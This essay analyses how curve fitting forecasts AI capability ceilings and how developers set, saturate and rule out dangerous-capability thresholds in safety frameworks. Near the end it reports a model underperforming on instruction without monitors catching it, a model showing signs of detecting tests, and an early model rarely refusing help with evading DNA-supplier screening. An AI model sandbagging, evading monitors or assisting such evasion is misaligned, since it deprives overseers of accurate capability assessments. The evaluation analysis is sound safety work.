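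One possible cause is that the tail is heavier than the method assumes, so the true scores curve upwards, away from the line. Another is that the test set lacks a rare kind of query. If one query in 5,000 is especially dangerous, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none of them, while a million queries from users will include about 200. Extending a line through the ordinary queries can't show how the model will respond to the dangerous ones.

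Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that the worst results in a large set of tasks stayed close to the forecast from a small set, and they discouraged any change that made the models riskier. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts from real users, the typical reduction for one small model was about threefold.

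## Can a curve fitted to past results show where progress will stop?

Many forecasts of a limit come from fitting a curve to past results and extending it until it flattens. A logistic curve is a common choice, because new technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t0 is the date at which the curve reaches half of L, the result at time t is

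y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Well before t0, the term e^(−k(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 hardly changes the result:

y ≈ L·e^(−k·t0)·e^(kt)

This is exponential growth, which has no ceiling. L and t0 now matter only through the product L·e^(−k·t0), and infinitely many pairs of values give the same product. Early results therefore can't distinguish a high ceiling that is far off from a low one that is close. With k = 1, a ceiling of 100 with t0 = 5 and a ceiling of 60 with t0 = 4.49 both give a product of 0.67:

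| Time | L = 100, t0 = 5 | L = 60, t0 = 4.49 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 58.3 | 2,009 |

A logistic curve that has reached 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the matching exponential, and at half its ceiling it is 50% below. Its growth rate is lower by the same percentages. METR (2026) reports that the uncertainty in a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is often a factor of two in both directions. With errors that large, one model's horizon couldn't reveal a ceiling until progress was about halfway to it. A long series of results can reveal a smaller shortfall, but analysts have to estimate the exponential's growth rate, k, from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can hide much of the shortfall.

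### The two-hour marathon

In *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (2019), Simon Angus, a data scientist and economist at Monash University, used the history of the world record to forecast when a man would first run an official marathon in under two hours. He also estimated that men could eventually run no faster than 1:58:05. Monash's *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032* announced that a man would probably break two hours in May of that year. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya broke two hours six years before that date, winning the London Marathon in 1:59:30 on April 26, 2026. Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished 11 seconds later in his first official marathon.

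Angus's model assumes that improvements get harder to achieve over time, so the record approaches a limit. Suppose the record falls from 2:10 to 2:05 in 25 years and to 2:02 in the next 25. The second gain is 60% of the first. If each later gain is also 60% of the one before, all future gains add up to 4.5 minutes, and the limit is 1:57:30. But if the latest record had been 2:01, the second gain would be 80% of the first, future gains would add up to 16 minutes, and the limit would be 1:45:00. A one-minute change in the latest record therefore moves the limit by 12.5 minutes. A real fit uses many more records, so each has less influence, but the limit can still move further than the record does.

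Angus's estimates have moved in this way. Monash Lens' *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, which he wrote after the race, gives the limits from three versions of the model:

| Year of estimate | World record used | Estimated limit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 3 min 34 s |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 4 min 55 s |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | 5 min 30 s |

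Over seven years, the record improved by a little over two minutes, while the model's estimated limit improved by a little over four. The record was therefore further from the estimated limit at the end than at the start.

The two-hour run came earlier than Angus forecast, but that doesn't refute his original limit of 1:58:05, which nobody has yet beaten. Forecasting a date depends mainly on how fast the record is falling now, while forecasting a limit depends on how that rate will change over many decades. Angus has since replaced the limit because new records changed the fit.

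The 2032 date was also a weaker prediction than the announcement suggested, because it marked when the estimated chance of a run under two hours on any given marathon day reached one in ten. Several fast marathons take place each year, so an earlier success was quite possible. If the chance had averaged only 3% per race, for example, the chance of at least one success in twenty races would have been 46%. The limit of 1:58:05 follows the same one-in-ten convention, so an even faster time was still possible under the model.

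In October 2023, after Kelvin Kiptum's record in Chicago, Angus moved the forecast date to March 2027. The new date was for a runner like Kiptum, whose performance was closer to the model's one-in-four line. Angus later calculated that the 2023 version gave a 1 in 4.3 chance of a time under two hours on the day of Sawe's run, and a 1 in 7.4 chance of one as fast as his. The original one-in-ten rule would therefore have put the revised date before April 2026. This means the 2023 update corrected more of the error than the change from 2032 to 2027 suggests. The 2023 limit also follows the one-in-four line. At one in ten, it would have been faster than 1:55:40 and further below the 2019 limit.

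The model also assumes that innovation in training, nutrition and equipment continues at a steady rate. Angus lists shoe technology among the things that had to go right for Sawe, though he doesn't estimate how many seconds it saved. If better shoes gave runners a one-off gain, the fitted curve would make gains seem to be shrinking more slowly than they are, and the estimated limit would be too fast. If further improvements of the same size follow, the faster limit may be right. The records so far would look the same in both cases. Officials could also restrict the shoes, as swimming's governing body did with full-body suits. Angus says in Associated Press' *Lowering the marathon mark* (2026) that with new rules on materials, runners near the theoretical limit "could be running a different kind of marathon".

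Evidence other than past records can help. In October 2019, Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in 1:59:40 at an event staged for the purpose in Vienna. The run didn't count as a record, but it showed, more than a decade before the forecast date, that a human could run that fast. Michael Joyner, a physiologist at the Mayo Clinic, had used what was known about runners' bodies to estimate a limit of 1:57:58 in 1991. Outside magazine called it "intriguing" that Angus's first limit was within seven seconds of Joyner's. But Angus's latest limit is almost four minutes faster than Joyner's, so the close match was probably a coincidence.

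### An S-curve for AI progress

Time horizons have followed a roughly exponential trend since 2019, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the data support a coming plateau about as well. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, was June 6, 2025. METR's researchers had fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and found a turning point far in the future.

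Such disagreements follow from the algebra when most of the data come from the early part of a curve. METR prefers an exponential for this reason, noting that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge and colleagues call exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are.

The logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes also give nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the total, while a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds adds less than 1. The logistic curve therefore depends mostly on models released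 within about a year, and it can miss the older ones by a large factor without raising its average error much.

The older models matter because the doubling time of a logistic curve lengthens from the start, whereas in METR's data it has shortened. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Its older set of tasks gave 109 days since 2024, so the speed-up didn't depend on the new tasks.

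Ge and colleagues' other model can produce a speed-up. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two parts, the ability of the base model and a boost from training it to reason step by step:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow a logistic curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The base part reached its turning point in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning part was projected to reach its turning point on June 6, 2026.

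Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off. Suppose three technologies each improve a system by 10% a month, for a combined 33%. Monthly growth falls to 21% when one levels off, to 10% when the second does, and to zero when the third does. Only a new technology can keep growth from slowing. They therefore forecast a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

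The measured errors do little to support the choice of logistic parts. When Ge and colleagues replaced them with exponential ones, the average squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. But the version with exponential parts includes METR's plain exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it should be able to match or beat METR's error of 340. It did much worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks but compared them on horizons.

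### The forecast and the results of 2026

The single logistic curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, which for this curve was June 6, 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a curve that fits the data well must have been below that level on June 6. Its ceiling therefore can't be much higher than four and a half hours. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list, with a horizon of about 5 hours. That was after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data but before they finished the paper. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the longest horizon was 27 hours by November 2026.

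These figures come from different sets of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the set METR introduced in January, and an increase of that size would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours. METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting success rates could cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%. A 35% cut would still leave more than 17 of the 27 hours, so neither the change of tasks nor the fitting method can explain why the single curve's ceiling was too low.

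The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so results from the first half of the year can't distinguish them. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, the exponential reaches just under 7 hours in July and between 10 and 11 hours by November 20. In the two-part model, the reasoning boost was halfway to its ceiling in June, so if the base part had nearly levelled off, the other half could at most double the horizon, to about 13 hours.

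The measured 27 hours is above both forecasts. But if the forecasts use GPT-5's higher figure from the January task set, the exponential reaches about 16 hours by November and the plateau is at about 21. The measurement is within a factor of two of both, so the level alone doesn't show which curve is right. The growth rate is better evidence, partly because it is less sensitive to errors in the human times, as ErnestScribbler found. A plateau beginning in mid-2026 should have lengthened the doubling time, but Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at only about 3.6 months.

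Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which extended the trend and allowed for some acceleration, came closest. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she thought her software engineering forecasts were "much too conservative", but the November figure was close to her original prediction.

The results don't refute Ge and colleagues' broader argument, because their forecast applied only if no new breakthrough arrived, and perhaps one did. But if any continued growth can count as evidence of a breakthrough, no result could contradict the forecast. A fair test would require saying beforehand which advances count as breakthroughs.

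The results also don't rule out a higher ceiling. If researchers knew that progress followed a logistic curve and that its growth rate was still at least 80% of the original, they could conclude that the ceiling was at least five times the current horizon of 27 hours, or 135 hours, but they could not put an upper limit on it. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked, so progress could be slowing on other kinds of work, as Naam argues from companies' internal figures.

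Even a clear bend in the curve would need careful interpretation, because its position depends on the scale. A logistic curve measured in hours steepens and then flattens, but on a logarithmic scale like METR's, the same curve flattens from the start. Uneven steps in task difficulty, like the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, could also produce a bend even if ability kept growing steadily.

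### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Extrapolation works better when researchers control the conditions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with the amount of such training. They described the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of compute C as

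R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting level, A is the asymptote, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, so it has the same problem early on. Far below C_mid, the gain is close to (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B, so raising A and C_mid together can leave the curve nearly unchanged.

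Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, where it closely matched the actual results. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to results from the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 45,000.

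These forecasts had advantages that forecasts of AI progress lack. The model, the problems and the training method stayed the same, and the compute was known exactly. A run can also get past its midpoint, C_mid, where the ceiling starts to show. With B = 2, roughly the value for the best method, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. The asymptotes from three repeated runs agreed to within about 0.02.

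The asymptote still changed when Khatri and colleagues changed the method. Because of rounding, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which disturbs the training. Correcting this by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had studied only the original method could have fitted a curve that matched the results closely and concluded that the model could never solve much more than half of the problems.

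A higher asymptote can also go with a slower start. Suppose two methods both begin at 20% with B = 1. Method X has an asymptote of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and method Y has an asymptote of 60% and a midpoint of 3,000:

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 49% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |

A developer who compared them after 1,000 GPU-hours would pick the worse one. Khatri and colleagues found this pattern when they let the model reason for longer. Raising its maximum output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the asymptote. Larger batches, in which the model attempts more problems before each update, had a similar effect. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while still improving on the held-out training problems, so whether learning seemed to have stopped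 depended on which test was used.

A fitted asymptote estimates the limit of one recipe, meaning a particular combination of model, data and training method. The effect of changing one part also depends on the others. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing the precision fix from it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the fix still helped the larger model. The larger model also had a much higher asymptote and surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

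Later work found that even within one recipe, it can be hard to tell whether a ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the training results with an average R² above 0.99, because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight. Between 27% and 73% of the total rise, the curve differs from the tangent at its midpoint by less than 2% of the rise. The plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were less reliable in programming and planning, where training was noisier.

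AI progress overall depends on a series of recipes, and developers can switch to a new one when the old one levels off. A forecast of where progress will stop must therefore account for what could prevent further switches or make them too expensive. One possible constraint is reinforcement-learning compute. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the amount used for the model's initial training. Starting from that share, a developer could increase reinforcement-learning compute about 27-fold before it matched the compute used for initial training. But OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and after one or two more increases of that size, further growth would require a much larger total budget. This constraint is a reason, independent of any fitted curve, to expect slower gains, although a better recipe could delay the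 slowdown by getting more from the same compute.

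## What do ceilings mean for dangerous-capability thresholds?

Developers have to decide before each release whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Unlike a forecast of where progress will stop, this decision can't wait for better data. Several developers have published safety frameworks for making it. These frameworks set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which developers say they will require stronger safeguards.

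These thresholds are written as descriptions rather than scores. In February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Its CBRN-4 threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, applied to models that could "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework by two abilities, either of which is enough. One is to develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The other ability is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened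 targets" when told only the goal.

No benchmark measures these abilities directly, so developers use narrower tests and set a cutoff score on each. A score below the cutoff can support a rule-out, an argument from test results that the model is below the capability threshold. A score above it leads to safeguards or further study. For example, Anthropic set two cutoffs for a lower biology threshold on a test of the steps needed to obtain and produce a dangerous virus. A score below 50% counts towards a rule-out, a score above 80% counts towards a rule-in, and anything in between leads to more evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza version and 90% on the coronavirus version, counting the best of five attempts.

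Ruling out a dangerous capability requires a different kind of test from ruling one in. A test for ruling it out should be easier than the dangerous task, because a model that fails the easy part can't do the whole. Passing an easy test proves little, so a test for ruling the capability in has to be so close to the dangerous task that success demonstrates the danger.

### A line no model can cross

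Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores at least 95% on a 200-item test, but 8% of the answer keys are wrong. A perfect model would get credit for the 184 items with correct keys. To reach the threshold of 190, it would also have to match at least six of the 16 wrong keys. If it has a 2% chance of matching each one, that would happen about once in two million attempts. The developer would therefore almost never classify a model as dangerous, however capable it was.

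One of Anthropic's evaluations may have come close to having a threshold above the highest score a model could get. To check whether models could do programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic used the 45 valid tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an estimated length of more than an hour. The threshold was 50%, or 22.5 tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, about as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in more than half of the tasks that o3 could not solve consistently, and long tasks were probably common among those. If 23 of the 45 tasks had tests that reject correct work, a model that failed those but solved all the others would score 22 and stay below the threshold. The result had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already put in place the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required.

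### Why a rule-out needs an upper limit

Even if all 45 tasks were sound, a score just below the line would not be enough for a rule-out, because chance could have lowered it. The upper confidence limit has to be below the line too:

score + 1.645 × SE < line

With the factor 1.645, a model whose true score is exactly at the line would pass this check only about 5% of the time. Opus 4.6's score of 21.24 out of 45 tasks is 47.2%. If we generalize from these tasks to similar ones, the standard error could be as large as 7.4 percentage points, which would put the upper limit at 59%. A model that solved 40 out of 100 tasks would have an upper limit of 48%, which would support a rule-out.

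The upper limit on ability rises very quickly as scores approach the ceiling. The table below applies the logistic curve to a flawless test of 100 equally difficult items. It gives ability in units above the items' difficulty, with a 95% limit on each side:

| Items passed | Best estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 98 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
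| 99 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | none | 3.5 | none |

As passes increase from 90 to 99, the lower limit on ability rises by 1.4 units and the upper limit by nearly five. A model that passes all 100 items probably has an ability of at least 3.5, but the result sets no upper limit. If errors in the answer key reduce the highest attainable score to 92%, the upper limit disappears at 92 passes instead of 100.

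METR's time horizons have the same weakness. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. If a framework had required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, METR's result could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 had reached it, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that.

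### The Opus 4.6 rule-out

For AI research, Anthropic built its own tests and based many of the lines on human working time. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculations in AI training. The line was a 300-fold speed-up, which Anthropic estimated would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, so better elicitation alone was enough to cross the line. On another task, it made the code for training a small language model run 34 times as fast, well above the line of four times. It fell short on the hardest version of a forecasting task and on the complex part of a compiler task, but Anthropic judged that the test suite was no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capability and decided to discontinue it.

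Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. It asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Its system card therefore reports that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

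Anthropic used this survey in a risk report, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) later found that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted towards the rule-out. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. The survey's title and wording also made its purpose clear, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

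The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of the staff might still have said yes. METR also doubted that ruling out full automation was enough. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI development enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use comes too late to inform a decision about release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that the company's system for making such decisions had "broken down".

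Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model." It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required only above the threshold.

### Exhausted tests in biology and cybersecurity

Opus 4.6 had also saturated most of the automated biology tests. It was the first Anthropic model to cross the lower cutoffs on all six tasks in a computational biology set. This meant that Anthropic could no longer rule out some abilities that a dangerous model would need, but the company stressed that it was not evidence of harm. In cybersecurity, for which the policy had no formal threshold, Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the Cybench tasks within 30 attempts and 66% of the CyberGym tasks in one attempt. Anthropic called all its cyber tests saturated, but that is true of CyberGym only if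 the highest attainable score is not much above 66%.

Later models left even less room. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human results on every automated AI research task. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic also considered whether AI was already speeding up its research, and attributed the model's unusually large gains to advances made by people.

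In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall. This method requires knowing only whether the new model is more capable, not by how much. But it can't be used for a developer's strongest model, and a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in one dangerous field.

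OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a rule-in can succeed even after a model reaches a benchmark's maximum score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen information about those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on the new version of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version clearly separated the two models and left plenty of room for higher scores.

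Yet a score of 39% would have been a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capability. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. A threshold of 50% on the new test would have classed Astra as safe, even though an attacker needs only some attacks to work.

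A working attack is also harder to dispute than a low score, because a model may fail on purpose, and concluding that it lacks a dangerous capability could then be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors catching it. This doesn't show that Astra did so in its real safety tests.

The same concern applies to the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's High level in biology and rose slightly on those for the Critical level. OpenAI rated the model High. Mowshowitz doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the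 public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

### Harder tasks, trials and outside testers

Replacing an exhausted test with a harder one is expensive when the tasks are long. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, not counting failed attempts. Finding skilled people who can spare four weeks may be harder than raising the money.

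Even then, the test might not last long. At the pace METR measured in November, the longest time horizon would reach 160 hours in about nine months. ARC-AGI-3, a video-game test that every leading model failed in March 2026, lasted less time than that, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% in September. In cybersecurity, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater of the security-testing firm Armadin that his company's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks. Slater's firm sells an alternative to such benchmarks, but the system cards show a similar pattern.

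Some new tests avoid leaked answers by using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. No model could have memorised them, but experiments are partly unpredictable, so the task has a ceiling of unknown height. With only 21 results, the score of a model that picks the right outcome 70% of the time would also have a standard error of 10 percentage points. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

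Controlled studies (uplift trials) measure more directly how much a model helps people. Anthropic gave 20 biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to write detailed plans for new biological workflows. Those who could use a model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet. But the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had not reached the dangerous level of ability.

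A trial of this size can show that a model helps, but it can't exclude occasional success. If ten people use a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to under 5% would take 59 people with no successes. Trials also take weeks, and their conditions are hard to keep constant. In another of Anthropic's trials, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus. Those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the older model was not necessarily more useful.

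Surveys are faster and can cover skills that no automatic test measures, such as judgment over a week-long project. METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "less than 1%" or a free choice of percentage. The new answer options would fix the problem with "below 50%", but people would still judge AI's effect on their own work poorly, as METR found in its earlier trials of programmers' productivity. A survey is therefore better as a warning sign than as the main support for a rule-out.

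Outside assessors can catch mistakes that a developer misses or has little incentive to find. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability rather than a clear improvement. Its most important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers use. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

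SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after it first got access, and its final report after 18. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to organise a large trial. Outside assessors may also lack full independence. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

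### Acting as if the model had crossed

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can apply the safeguards anyway. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

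The argument for precaution depends on how the harm of omitting needed safeguards compares with the cost of adding unneeded ones. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of H from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above C/H. If the loss is 100 times the cost, that threshold is 1%, so a survey showing only that the chance is below 50% can't settle whether to use safeguards.

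Critics can object that this imposes burdensome safeguards against a danger nobody has demonstrated. A model may max out a test because the test is easy, and if that alone triggered restrictions, a developer with weak tests would restrict harmless models. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and tasks with no apparent connection to security. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. If attackers have other tools, locking out defenders could make everyone less safe.

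This objection is much stronger against restrictions on users than against precautions inside a company. Storing a model securely, monitoring its actions and writing a risk assessment have little effect on users, and a developer can relax these precautions if later tests are reassuring. For Opus 4.6, the required security was already in place, so acting as if the model had crossed the research threshold mainly meant writing the sabotage report. Restrictions on users can also be narrow. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions in those fields.

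Precaution is most convincing when several tests have failed to rule out a dangerous capability and a plausible route to serious harm remains. Developers should also state what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards. Otherwise, they could keep the safeguards indefinitely or drop them when they became inconvenient.

### Setting the line in advance

Developers could avoid the worst of these problems by auditing a random sample of each test's items and publishing the estimated highest attainable score alongside the threshold, so that anyone could see whether the threshold was reachable. Anthropic often published a human baseline instead, which can help in choosing a threshold but doesn't show how high scores can go. On a virology test with images, for example, Anthropic set the threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

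The line should also be well below the maximum, where the test can still distinguish models on either side of it. For example, Anthropic's test of the steps needed to produce a virus has lines at 50% and 80%, and models have scored about 90% on both versions, so both lines are reachable. The test needs enough items too. If the line is at 50% and a model's true score is 40%, a test needs about 150 items for an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the line. With 45 items, the model would have to be much further below the line for the same chance.

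Finally, a framework should name each test's replacement before any model exhausts the test. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels, so a harder set is already in use. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI built the new version of ExploitBench only after Astra had scored 100% on the old one. Anthropic had set no cutoff in advance for its staff survey. It had promised, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage report for every more capable frontier model, but this next step was a safeguard rather than a test.

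Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. In the virus-reconstruction trial, Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which made the threshold harder for a model to cross. The change did not affect the result, because the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 errors. If the group had averaged three, it would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and outsiders would have had reason to ask whether Anthropic made the change before or after it saw the results.
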